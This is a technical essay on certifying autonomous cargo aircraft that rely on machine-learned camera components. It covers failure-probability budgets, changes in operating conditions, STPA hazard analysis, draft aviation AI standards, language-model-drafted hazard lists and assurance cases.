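Suppose the operator moves the cargo aeroplane to an airport where one approach in 20, instead of one in 1,000, has low sun on a wet runway. Every approach is still within the ODD, and the software is unchanged. But each camera model now gives a wrong height with a probability of 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 50 times its budget. Both models are wrong together with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The altimeter check misses one in 1,000 of these cases, so the probability of an undetected wrong height rises from 10⁻¹⁰ at the old airport to 5 × 10⁻⁹, five times the limit for a catastrophic condition.

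Pai requires the system around the model to ensure that the model receives only inputs that are within the ODD and consistent with the data its developers used. Software can reject a single picture of a snow-covered runway if the ODD excludes snow, but it cannot tell from one picture that low sun on a wet runway is more common than originally assumed, because the ODD permits every such picture. To detect that, the operator would have to record conditions over many flights. This would not take long in this example, because after 100 approaches the operator would expect five with low sun on a wet runway, compared with probably none under the original assumption.

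A probability budget therefore needs an expiry condition. Pai suggests that engineers state how long they expect the distribution of inputs to remain stable. In its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA asks developers to consider the conditions a component will meet throughout the product's life. If conditions later move outside that range, the FAA would handle this through its existing programme for aircraft in service. That programme can correct problems once somebody notices them, so engineers should decide in the PSSA which conditions the operator must record and when the aeroplane must stop relying on the cameras.

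The ODD should also include unusual inputs, such as images taken through a dirty lens or images of a damaged sign. Developers often test separately for robustness, which is a model's ability to cope with disturbed inputs. Pai argues that poor robustness usually results from an inadequate ODD, and proposes dividing the permitted error between disturbed and ordinary inputs. If engineers reserved 0.02 of the break-even rate of 0.124 for dirty lenses and damaged signs, 0.104 would be left for ordinary inputs.

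The training and test sets should also contain conditions in the same proportions as the ODD, or engineers should weight the results to correct for the difference. Durand and colleagues, who worked on an autonomous cargo aircraft at Xwing, never split images from one landing between the two sets, so that the model cannot score well just because it trained on nearly identical images. A separate certification team holds the test set, and developers never have access to it.

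Xwing trained its runway detector on images from all the airports it served and from alternates. Durand and colleagues call this "healthy" overfitting. It makes sense for an aircraft with fixed routes, but the low failure rate applies only to those airports, and the evidence does not cover an emergency diversion elsewhere.

### Estimating the failure rate of a finished model

Pai starts with the budget and derives the network's requirements from it. Durand and colleagues also derive a limit from an FHA, of 10⁻⁴ per approach for failing to detect the runway, but they focus on measuring whether a finished model meets it.

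Durand and colleagues have 3,488 real test images, but these come from only nine flights. Showing a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴ per approach with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 approaches without a failure. They therefore run the model on simulated images, which they select with an algorithm called Bayesian safety validation.

The engineers describe the ODD with a few variables and assign each a probability distribution. The published example uses two variables, the approach angle and the distance to the runway. The algorithm tests the model at one combination of values, then uses the results so far to choose the next. It concentrates on the boundary between success and failure and on failures that are likely to occur in service. It uses these points to build a simple approximation of where the model fails. The failure probability is the share of the ODD in the failure region,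 weighted by how likely each condition is. This is Pai's formula with an estimate in place of *I*(*x*).

Durand and colleagues stopped the algorithm after 33 iterations to illustrate what an applicant could do about a poor result. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, or 58 times the limit. Developers could improve the model in the regions where it failed, or narrow the ODD by switching on the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it met the limit.

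Narrowing the ODD is legitimate, but another system then has to guide the aeroplane until the detector takes over, and that system needs its own row in the FHA and its own budget. A narrower ODD also leaves less time to react if the detector finds nothing, since an aeroplane flying at 60 metres per second covers two nautical miles in about a minute.

The estimate in the example cannot be compared directly with the limit. The algorithm estimates how often the detector fails at a randomly chosen distance and angle, whereas the limit applies to a whole approach, during which the aeroplane passes through every distance. A detector that always failed at one particular distance would have a low estimated failure probability, yet it would fail at some point on every approach. Engineers need a rule like Pai's six detections in 12 to decide how many failures make an approach unsafe. They also need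 to include in the ODD model a variable for every condition that affects the detector. If the model includes only distance and angle, sampling from it cannot reveal failures caused by low sun.

Durand and colleagues treat the model as a black box and argue that engineers can assess its performance much as they test hardware. They report that EASA considers an estimated failure probability necessary but also expects other evidence about the model's performance.

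### The industry standard

SAE International and EUROCAE have been developing a joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. It is intended to fill the gap that trained weights leave in DO-178C. As of early December 2026, it is still a draft. EUROCAE once planned to publish it by the end of 2025, and the two bodies later aimed for June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists a target of 31 December 2026, with supporting information and worked examples to follow in June 2027.

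SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, describes what the standard would require of a safety assessment. Engineers would still carry out an FHA, but they could not use the standard if the FHA resulted in a level above C. The first edition covers only models that developers train on labelled examples before the aircraft enters service. It applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft but does not cover information security or human factors.

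The cargo aeroplane's camera software only just qualifies, because it could not stay at level C without the altimeter check and the comparator to protect against its errors. The draft therefore gives designers of autonomous aircraft an incentive to surround learned components with conventional safeguards, which the PSSA must show to be independent.

The presentation is less clear about probability budgets. One slide treats a deployed model as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The statements are compatible if "correct" means the model meets its required error rate, but then somebody has to derive that rate from the safety assessment. Pai says parts of this work have informed the committee's drafting.

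### European and American regulators

EASA is developing its AI rules partly in response to the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 contains detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the notice is the first step of a rulemaking task, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

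One objective in EASA's earlier guidance is for applicants to provide measurable bounds on how well a model generalises, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Pai's sample-size calculation is meant to provide such bounds. EASA also commissioned MLEAP, a two-year project to find practical ways of showing that data are representative and that a model will generalise. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more autonomous systems until later.

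At first, EASA will not accept learned components that contain items at level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that EASA does not allow a lower level merely because a learned component is a small part of a larger system. The cargo aeroplane's designers would rely on an independent check, which is a better argument than size, but they would be wise to ask EASA whether it accepts that argument before building an aeroplane that depends on it.

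The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. Its roadmap keeps the existing SAE methods for determining the assurance level and recommends starting with functions whose failure would have minor effects. In an early project, Collins Aerospace used a small level D neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, and agreed with the FAA on what evidence would show compliance.

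According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft standard concentrates on the development process instead of the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of each model and show that the deployed system meets them:

- precision, meaning how closely the output agrees with the data;
- behaviour inside and outside the ODD;
- expected error in use;
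- statistical confidence in the output;
- sensitivity to small changes in the input;
- completeness of the data across the ODD.

Pai's method gives a requirement for the expected error and a sample size to support it. It is little help in setting requirements for sensitivity or for behaviour outside the operational design domain. The FAA's approach handles correlated images better than a process standard would, because engineers can find out how often errors coincide only by testing the finished component.

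None of this yet amounts to accepted guidance for a learned component at level A. In its roadmap, the FAA thought regulators might agree on methods for highly critical systems within three to five years, between 2027 and 2029. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which reports on work from 2021 to 2024, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues examined a level A system that aligns an aircraft with the runway. They carried out safety assessments at several levels to find failure conditions that arise from the nature of machine learning, and wrote example requirements to address them. They say the approach needs further work before it is robust and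 practical.

The FAA's roadmap also points out that engineers need to know what a component's abnormal behaviour looks like to analyse how it can fail, and that they may be unable to identify this behaviour in advance for a learned component. Better statistics would not remove this difficulty.

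## Hazards that an analysis of failures can miss

An aircraft can be dangerous even when every part works as specified. *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) gives the example of an Airbus A320 whose software kept the thrust reversers closed until it detected a landing, to prevent them from opening in the air. The software's test for a landing involved a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. On one unusual landing, the reversers did not open until nine seconds after touchdown, and the pilots could not override the software. The aircraft overran the runway, crashed and caught fire.

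The late deployment of the reversers could still be classed as a failure condition, because a mistake in the requirements counts as an error. But nothing had broken, and the software met its specification. Engineers who go through a list of functions and ask how each could break may not think of such a case.

Autonomous aircraft have more opportunities for this kind of accident because their software makes more of the decisions. The software may misinterpret a scene that the sensors have measured correctly. Two systems may give commands that are sensible separately but conflict. For example, a comparator may command a climb for a go-around while the collision avoidance system commands a descent to pass below another aircraft. The aircraft may also meet a situation outside its operational design domain, such as arriving at a runway that the airport closed that morning and marked with large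 crosses.

### A correct detection of the wrong runway

Suppose the cargo aeroplane starts flying to an airport with two parallel runways 300 metres apart, and its flight plan names the right-hand one. The camera software reports the aeroplane's position relative to whichever runway is nearest the middle of the picture, a rule its developers chose when the aeroplane served only single-runway airports.

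In a crosswind from the left, the aeroplane must point its nose left of its path to fly straight. From three kilometres away, the left-hand runway is 5.7 degrees to the left of the path. If the aeroplane is flying at 60 metres per second, a crosswind of just over three metres per second is enough to bring that runway nearer the middle of the picture than the right-hand one.

The cameras then accurately measure the aeroplane's position relative to the left-hand runway, and their measurements agree. Both runways are at the same elevation, so the altimeter check detects no error. The autopilot steers to the left-hand runway, where another aircraft may be waiting to take off.

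The engineers' fault tree gave a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ per flight for an undetected wrong height, but that figure does not cover this case, in which the height is right. If one in 50 of the operator's approaches is to such an airport with the wind from that side, the aeroplane will head for the wrong runway on all of those approaches, even with more reliable cameras.

### System-theoretic process analysis

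Nancy Leveson of MIT developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find hazards of this kind as well as failures. It treats an accident as a result of inadequate control. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, provide the practical manual, and Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues (2016), in *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft*, show how it works on a military helicopter. There are four steps:

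1. Engineers name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. For the cargo aeroplane, one loss is a death, and one hazard is an approach to a runway that the aeroplane has no clearance to use.
2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The air traffic controller instructs the remote pilot, the remote pilot commands the autopilot, and the autopilot moves the control surfaces. Information flows back through the cameras, altimeter and satellite receiver. Each controller also has a process model, meaning its picture of the current situation. The autopilot's process model includes a position relative to "the runway", but not which runway it is.
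3. They look for unsafe control actions. Any command may be unsafe if the controller does not give it, gives it in the wrong situation, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.
4. They work out why a controller might act in this way, and write requirements to prevent it.

The third and fourth steps might give these results for the wrong runway:

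| Type | Unsafe control action | Possible reason | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The comparator does not withdraw the position when the cameras track the wrong runway | It checks only the height | It must withdraw the position if the cameras and satellite navigation differ by more than 100 metres sideways |
| Given in the wrong situation | The autopilot continues to a runway that the controller has given to other traffic | The controller changed the runway after the link was lost | Controllers must keep the planned runway clear for an aeroplane that has lost its link |
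| Given too late | The remote pilot orders a go-around just before touchdown | The display shows a perfectly centred approach | The display must identify the runway the aeroplane is approaching |
| Stopped too soon | The autopilot breaks off a go-around and descends | The cameras have found a runway again | The autopilot must ignore the cameras until a new approach begins |

In the second row, the new satellite check would not help because the aeroplane is heading for the runway in its outdated flight plan. The solution is a procedure for air traffic controllers, which engineers could easily miss if they studied only the landing system.

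STPA does not produce a probability, so engineers still need severity classes to set probability limits for equipment failures, and fault trees to show that the equipment meets those limits.

In a 2025 paper on MIT's list of publications, Banik, Kim and colleagues applied the method to similar systems, uncrewed aircraft that use a camera and printed markers to take off and land vertically. They identified unsafe control actions in the combined vision and flight control system and proposed ways to prevent them.

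### The braking comparison

In 2014, Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the original ARP4761, using the wheel brake example printed in that handbook. They did not commission a new ARP4761 assessment. They took the published example as the result of the standard process, analysed the same brakes with STPA and compared the two. Abrecht and colleagues summarise the main differences:

| | ARP4761 example | STPA |
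|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Mostly probability limits, with some on development assurance and independence | Functional requirements on what the design must do or avoid |
| Usual remedy | Redundancy and monitors | Wider design changes, including removal of the hazard |
| Pilots | Outside the system, mainly as a safeguard against equipment failures | Part of the system, with their own unsafe actions |
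| Software | Left out of the probability analysis and passed to a software standard | Analysed like any other part, with its own safety requirements |

*A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a post on a system safety mailing list, quotes researchers' conclusion that STPA identified hazards that the ARP4761 process omitted, particularly ones involving software, human factors and operations. The post started a debate about that conclusion.

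One participant, Matthew Squair, pointed out that the comparison was only with a worked example. Handbook examples teach a method, so their writers may leave out hazards that a real project team would include. STPA's developer was also among the people who reran the example. Ladkin (2014), replying under the same title, defended rerunning a worked example as a standard way to compare methods, but was wary of generalising from it. Researchers often improve a technique and then show that it does better on a chosen example.

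Ladkin nevertheless agreed that the traditional methods miss important hazards. One of his examples is a Boeing 777 that pitched without a command near Perth in 2005 because of an error in how its software started up. He thought engineers could do much better by adding checks to the methods they already use, without learning a new model of accidents.

A thorough team could also identify this hazard without STPA, because the FHA already covers malfunctions and operating conditions. If the team applies the guideword "wrong output" to the cargo aeroplane's function, "provide position relative to the runway", one possible answer is a position relative to a different runway. But the guideword does not prompt the team to ask how many runways the airport has. The missing runway number is easier to notice in a diagram of the information the autopilot has.

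### Later comparisons

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), a report for the FAA, summarises 60 uses of STPA in aviation. In one, from 2017, researchers at MIT and the US Air Force compared STPA directly with FHA. Separate expert teams applied the two methods to an uncrewed aircraft that automatically detects and avoids other traffic. The researchers sorted cases of unsafe coordination between controllers into nine categories. The FHA did not cover five of these categories, which contained about 45% of the known hazardous scenarios. In the other four, it missed 55% of the scenarios that STPA had identified, so it missed about three-quarters of the scenarios overall.

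This is a large gap, but STPA is meant to handle coordination well, and the figures include only hazards that the FHA missed. A fair test would also count the hazards that only the FHA team found.

A case from Rolls-Royce is harder to dismiss because hindsight cannot explain a prediction made years before the incidents. In 2014, STPA revealed a potentially catastrophic common cause and 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour in an engine control system that had already passed the standard assessments and two years of flight tests. Other companies' aircraft used control systems with the same intended functions, which the FAA approved without STPA. In two later incidents, such systems unexpectedly shut down both engines in the way the analysis had predicted. The summary does not include how many of the other predictions came true.

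In a 2020 study, separate expert teams analysed a cooling system with STPA, fault trees, and failure modes and effects analysis, which starts from the possible failures of each part. None of the teams knew about the incidents that had occurred in service, and only the STPA results included the design flaws behind them. Abrecht and colleagues compared their helicopter results with an independent traditional analysis and report that STPA found all the causes in that analysis, plus others involving design, human behaviour and interactions between parts. Their study covered only the warnings linked to the electrical and flight control systems.

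Engineers at the helicopter maker Bell planned to add their STPA results to the standard assessments, but found that some of the unsafe behaviours did not fit into an FHA because it allowed only certain types of cause. This suggests that even a carefully completed FHA can leave out unsafe behaviours that STPA identifies.

Thomas helped to develop STPA, and the 60 summaries are almost uniformly favourable, so they are a poor guide to how often the method works badly. The report's own evaluation was mainly a survey of experts from regulators and NASA, including about 20 from the FAA, who had learned STPA and tried it on real systems. Each question drew agreement from more than two-thirds of them, including one on whether STPA addresses important gaps in current methods. The experts did not apply the method to a full certification project.

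The results of STPA also depend heavily on who performs it. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a government project that had applied STPA for several years to an important information system. Of 70 items in the STPA standard, the team had not addressed 57, had partly addressed ten and had fully addressed none. Its engineers were talented, but they had no formal training in STPA and no experienced facilitator. The low scores are partly unfair, because the standard did not exist for most of the project. The audit also shows why STPA is hard to evaluate. Supporters who attribute poor results to poor execution need to define good execution before they see the results.

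### Using STPA in certification

SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) gives companies and their customers such a definition, but it is not specific to aircraft. SAE's committee for aircraft safety assessment has also drafted AIR6913, on using STPA alongside ARP4754B and ARP4761A. Thomas (2025), in *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance*, reports that 48 of the 80 members who voted (60%) approved the draft, which needed 75%. Every member who voted against it proposed wording that they would accept, so the disagreement may have been more about the text than about whether to use STPA.

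ASTM has been drafting a guide for aircraft too, according to MIT's *STPA in Industry Standards and Processes* (2024). As of 2024, the FAA had no guidance for companies that wanted to base a safety submission on STPA. Thomas and Van Houdt add that companies have little reason to volunteer results from a new method when those results may raise concerns that regulators would not otherwise examine.

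For now, designers of autonomous aircraft can use STPA to find rows missing from the FHA and requirements missing from the PSSA. Downes and Chung proposed a similar combination, in which engineers apply HAZOP guidewords to each command in an STPA control loop. They ranked pairs of methods by how many features of a hazard each pair covered, and STPA with HAZOP came first, but they acknowledge that the scoring was somewhat subjective.

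### NASA's proposal for a computational FHA

Mbaye and colleagues examined why the FHA is difficult to apply to new kinds of aircraft. They found that ARP4761A specifies the contents of the table and gives examples, but has little detail on how to identify functions or account for interactions. Without a systematic method, the list of functions often varies with the expert who writes it. One engineer might list "find the runway" and another "find the assigned runway", and only the second would be likely to consider the parallel runway.

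Severity is also harder to judge because an autonomous aircraft may have several missions, configurations and levels of autonomy. Engineers need these details to write the FHA, but many of them do not exist early in design.

Mbaye and colleagues propose a computational functional hazard assessment. Analysts first use language-processing software to search incident reports and other records for relevant hazards. They then describe the aircraft's functions in a formal modelling language, including how the functions interact with people and surroundings. Finally, they simulate many combinations of faults and operating conditions, and repeat the simulations when the design changes. Experts still decide what is relevant.

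Each part could help reveal the parallel-runway hazard. Pilots sometimes line up with the wrong runway too, so a search of incident reports would probably bring up the hazard even though no autonomous cargo aeroplane has a service record. A formal model would require engineers to state where the autopilot gets the runway's identity. Simulation would reveal the problem only if someone had included an airport with parallel runways and a crosswind. Mbaye and colleagues acknowledge that simulations still reflect the analyst's assumptions. They also warn that incident records are incomplete because some reports are voluntary.

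NASA has tried some of the tools, but Mbaye and colleagues say the early efforts did not integrate the tools well enough to update the models continually from new data. They present the full process as a concept that needs further work, and they do not test whether engineers who use it find more hazards than those who write an ordinary FHA.

### Hazard lists drafted by language models

Language models can quickly work through many combinations of commands and guidewords. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses them to apply the STPA checklist to software that relies on machine learning. It reports that the models were effective at exploring different problems systematically, and leaves engineers to review the results and decide what to change.

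In *Improving System Safety in Aviation* (October 2025), Martins, da Silva and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, to perform the first step of STPA by extracting losses, hazards and safety constraints from documents that describe how an aviation system will operate. The model missed 19% of the items in the reference analyses (81% recall), and about 20% of the items it produced were wrong (about 80% precision).

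A second set of models checked the output and recognised incorrect sentences with 89% accuracy. Such a check can remove invented hazards, but it cannot restore those the first model left out. Of the 134 documents in the dataset, 99 were AI-generated and may be tidier than real ones. The error rates are probably out of date, since much more capable models are now available. Even with newer models, a hazard missing from both the reference analysis and the model's list would not count as an omission.

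More recent work uses stronger evidence. *SAFARI* (2026) tests several leading models on tasks from real hazard analyses in the car industry, including finding hazards and grading their risk. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes tools that generate scenarios from aviation incident reports. These tools produce combinations of circumstances meant to help engineers identify failure conditions. They do not classify severity, which remains a task for qualified analysts.

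The drafting tool can have hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to perform STPA. The hazards include model calls that nobody logs, a report that goes out with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. Engineers who rely on such a tool therefore need to keep its inputs, model version and outputs with the FHA. They would also do well to write their own list of hazards before reading the model's, because a fluent draft may discourage them from looking for what it leaves out.

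### When a hazard list is complete enough

Thomas and Van Houdt describe a Boeing chief pilot who asked how engineers could prove that they had thought of every way an automated flight test system could go wrong. The engineers applied STPA and found many scenarios missing from the earlier list, although Boeing had already used the system for similar tests. Finding them did not prove that the new list was complete.

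Ladkin reports that Daniel Jackson reanalysed a system from one of Leveson's books with Alloy, a language for checking formal models, and found things that the STPA had missed. Jan Sanders, a member of Ladkin's group, then used another method and found more that Jackson seemed to have missed.

Engineers can check whether they have covered every combination in their model. In an FHA, they can check that they have applied each failure type to each function, and in STPA, that they have considered each command in all four ways. Ladkin criticises traditional methods for lacking reliable checks of this kind. But these checks cannot reveal a function or controller missing from the model. If the engineers left the air traffic controller out of the cargo aeroplane's control structure, they could complete every row and still miss the change of runway.

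Two independent teams can help to estimate what is missing. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team has found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it has found the same share of all hazards, the total is:

40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

The teams have found 46 different hazards between them, which leaves about four that neither has found. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. If neither team thought about parallel runways, any hazards involving them would be missing from both lists and would not affect the estimate. Teams with different backgrounds and methods are less likely to miss the same hazards, so two language models with similar training data would be a poor choice.

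Another test, used in the cooling system study, is to give a team the design of an older system whose accidents they do not know about and see whether they find the causes. This measures how well the team and method work on hazards that have already caused harm, so it is weaker evidence of how well they would work on an aircraft with new functions.

Flight experience can reveal hazards that nobody imagined, but only if they are common. If 10,000 flights pass without a dangerous event that is missing from the list, the engineers can be 95% confident that such events occur on fewer than three flights in 10,000. For one-hour flights, that upper bound is still 300,000 times the limit for a single catastrophic failure condition.

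Engineers cannot show that the list is complete, so they should include some safeguards that do not depend on it. A requirement to go around whenever the aeroplane is more than 100 metres to the side of its planned approach would protect against lining up with the wrong runway, a steering fault and causes that nobody has listed, but not against a plan that names the wrong runway.

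## Arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable

An aircraft that meets all its written requirements still carries some risk, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. The case for accepting it needs three claims: the requirements are the right ones, the aircraft meets them, and the remaining risk is acceptable. The FHA and PSSA mainly support the first claim. The second needs evidence from the SSA, tests and service data. The third also needs an acceptance criterion, which defines how much risk is tolerable and for whom, and cannot be derived from any analysis of the aircraft.

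In their EUROCONTROL study, Stoker and Simpson separated the claim that safety requirements are sufficient from the claim that an aircraft meets them. They looked for requirements that would make unmanned military flights acceptably safe "subject to complete and correct implementation", but had no particular aircraft to assess against them.

### Six premises

The three claims break down into six premises. For each one, the table gives evidence that the cargo aeroplane's engineers could offer and a finding that would defeat the premise.

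| Claim | Premise | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right requirements | The list of functions and failure conditions is complete enough | Separate FHA and STPA teams; records of similar aircraft | A dangerous event that is not on the list, such as an approach to the wrong parallel runway |
| Right requirements | The severity classes are right | Simulator trials with ordinary pilots; population data | Remote pilots who miss a frozen position that the FHA expects them to notice |
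| Right requirements | The requirements are sufficient | Fault trees; common cause studies | One airport survey that misleads both the cameras and the altimeter check |
| Requirements met | The finished aeroplane meets them | SSA; failure data; software records; tests of the camera models | Test approaches that include too little low sun |
| Requirements met | The assumptions hold in operation | Route surveys; dispatch rules; flight records | A fallback runway that closes |
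| Acceptable risk | The criterion is defensible | Existing rules; comparison with crewed flights; public consultation | A criterion that ignores some of the people at risk |

The argument fails if any of its six premises is false. If engineers are 95% confident in each premise, and their doubts are independent, they can be only 74% confident in all six. To be 95% confident overall, they would need about 99% confidence in each. Nobody can measure such confidence precisely, but the calculation shows why more camera tests cannot make up for a carelessly compiled list of failure conditions.

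Doubt about the argument also adds to the risk. The fault tree gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour that both cameras report the same wrong height and the altimeter check misses it. Suppose there is a one in 100 chance that the engineers have overlooked a common cause that makes the check useless. The probability would then be 10⁻⁷, so this doubt contributes:

0.01 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁹

That is ten times the calculated figure and uses up the whole limit for a catastrophic condition. Making the altimeter more reliable would hardly change the total, so the engineers would do better to spend the money on an independent review of the common mode analysis.

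### A small assurance case

An assurance case sets out such an argument so that other people can check it. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, with rectangles for claims, circles for evidence and a diamond on any claim that nobody has finished supporting. In words, part of the case for the cargo aeroplane might look like this:

- Main claim: on the approved routes, the risk from both cameras reporting the same wrong height is acceptable, even with the link lost.
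  1. Both cameras report the same wrong height no more than 10⁻⁷ times per flight hour. Evidence: 30,000 simulated approaches in low sun on wet runways, with no shared error. Assumptions: no more than one approach in 1,000 has these conditions, and the models share no errors in others.
  2. The altimeter check misses no more than one in 1,000 of these errors. Evidence: 3,000 tests without a miss, and records of level A development.
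  3. No single cause can defeat both the cameras and the check. Evidence: the common mode analysis, including the source of each airport survey.
  4. The aeroplane can climb away safely whenever the check rejects a height. Evidence: flight tests above 35 metres. Nobody has yet supported this claim for lower heights.
  5. The resulting probability of 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour is acceptable. Evidence: the limit of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic condition.

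Laying out the case reveals three weaknesses. The fourth claim is unfinished, so the main claim does not yet follow. The first claim depends on an assumption that cannot be tested with simulated approaches in low sun, because the models may share errors in fog or over fresh snow. The fifth claim covers only one failure condition, and a case for the whole aeroplane would have to add up all of them.

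An engineer who is trying to support a claim may stop looking for evidence against it. A reviewer from outside the project should therefore try to defeat each claim, for example by searching for scenes in which both models fail.

### From hazards to proofs in the Swift safety case

Denney, Pai and Pohl (2011), in *Automating the Generation of Heterogeneous Aviation Safety Cases*, built part of a real safety case for the Swift, an electric unmanned aircraft at NASA's Ames Research Center. A pilot on the ground could fly the Swift, or its autopilot could follow a stored flight plan.

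They began with ten hazards from an earlier unmanned aircraft that had much in common with the Swift. They added more by brainstorming and by studying design documents, and an expert on the aircraft confirmed the additions. They then graded hazards by likelihood and severity for a given phase of flight. Hazards in the worst combinations needed measures to reduce the risk, which led to safety requirements. These examples are for the approach:

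| Hazard | Likelihood and severity | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of the antenna for the ground station link | Probable, major | After the aircraft detects the loss of communication, a failsafe autopilot takes control within a set time |
| Failure of the air data probe | Remote, hazardous | After the aircraft detects the failure, the failsafe autopilot forces a controlled spiral to the ground |
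| Wrong waypoint data | Remote, hazardous | The autopilot interprets commands correctly, and no command makes it carry out an unsafe manoeuvre |

In an airliner FHA, severity alone sets the probability limit, and engineers must then show that the design meets it. In the Swift method, they estimate the likelihood first, and a hazard that seems rare enough may need no special treatment. An optimistic estimate could therefore prevent a requirement from being written. Denney and colleagues used placeholder likelihoods and severities of their own, and warn that these do not reflect the Swift's actual risks. For instance, they graded a front wheel steering failure as hazardous during approach, although they listed no known consequence in that phase.

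They next broke the requirement for safe manoeuvres into smaller ones. One is that the autopilot must calculate the right commands for the control surfaces, including the ailerons, which roll the aircraft. The safety argument is broken down in the same way. Its top claim is that the Swift is safe at a given site, in certain weather, for a specified mission and configuration. The claims below it cover hazards during the descent, then the avionics, the software, the autopilot and finally the aileron calculation.

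At the lowest level, the AUTOCERT tool divided the claim about the ailerons into formulas that automated theorem provers could check. Denney and colleagues converted the proofs into further steps of the argument. These steps link a claim about the whole aircraft to individual lines of code. Such links are difficult to make by hand and to keep up to date when the code changes.

The proofs are only as useful as the higher-level claims they support. They assume that the software's library functions work as specified, which someone must establish by testing or inspection. Denney and colleagues also left the claim that the autopilot is correct unfinished, because a correct design and implementation may still not meet the needs of the whole aircraft. Several failsafe requirements apply only after the aircraft has detected a failure, but one of the failure modes the study lists is the failsafe autopilot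 not detecting a loss of communication.

The team that operated the Swift relied on the much simpler argument that any crash would be inside the test range. In an emergency, the team would normally try a backup pilot link first, then the autopilot, then a forced spiral to the ground. NASA's review boards were satisfied with evidence that a crash outside the range was unlikely.

The range safety officer typically worked back from a target of 10⁻⁶ casualties per flight hour to the highest acceptable population density. For a notional aircraft that crashes once in 1,000 hours and endangers anyone within 100 square metres, the limit is:

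10⁻⁶ ÷ (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ km²) = 10 people per square kilometre

This argument depends only on a crash rate, a count of the people below and a dependable way to keep the aircraft in the area, so the autopilot doesn't have to be correct. It is the better argument wherever an operator can use it. The cargo aeroplane's operator can't use it because the aeroplane has to pass over houses to land.

Denney and colleagues also describe a proposal to pair each safety argument with a second argument for trusting the first one's evidence. For the Swift, the second argument would have had to start with the placeholder grades.

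### Where the argument for a learned component begins

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides templates for the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. The method, from the University of York, is mainly for models that finish learning before they enter service. Its six stages are defining the scope, setting requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Developers may have to return to an earlier stage if results are poor.

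The developers start from the system safety requirements, which in aviation come from the FHA and PSSA. They first state what the component must do without mentioning machine learning. In one example, a self-driving car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians in their correct positions. The developers then translate this into a measurable requirement that the box the model draws around a pedestrian be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

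The cargo aeroplane's developers would similarly need to translate their height limit into a limit on the model's error in pixels. A camera channel must not overstate height by more than ten metres. One kilometre from the runway, ten metres of height corresponds to an angle of about 0.57 degrees. If the camera has 50 pixels per degree and the distance used is correct, the model must not misplace the runway vertically by more than about 29 pixels.

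The AMLAS template includes an explicit assumption that the requirements given to the component are correct. Hawkins and colleagues leave the justification of this assumption to the safety case for the whole system. This division of work is sensible, but it means that errors in the FHA can remain even if the AMLAS argument has no flaws. If nobody required the cameras to identify the assigned runway, the developers could complete all six stages for a model that guides the aeroplane to the wrong one.

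AMLAS also takes the acceptable level of risk as an input. Hawkins and colleagues suggest three sources for it: the performance of an existing system, established standards, and the views of experts, users and others with a stake in the decision. These sources can give different acceptable levels of risk for the same aircraft.

### Choosing an acceptance criterion

Stoker and Simpson's top-level claim was that unmanned military flights outside segregated airspace would be acceptably safe. They defined this as posing no greater risk to other airspace users than manned military flights, with the risk also reduced as far as reasonably practicable. European air traffic safety policy required this reduction. Stoker and Simpson set no absolute limits for hazards that already existed with manned aircraft.

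A comparison with crewed flights is intuitive, but the result depends on whose deaths the engineers count. Suppose the cargo aeroplane crashes twice per million flight hours, while a crewed version crashes once, and each crash of the crewed version kills its only pilot. On the route described earlier, an average crash kills 0.21 people on the ground.

| Per million flight hours | Crewed | Uncrewed |
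|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 1 | 2 |
| Deaths on the ground | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Deaths of pilots | 1 | 0 |
| All deaths | 1.21 | 0.42 |

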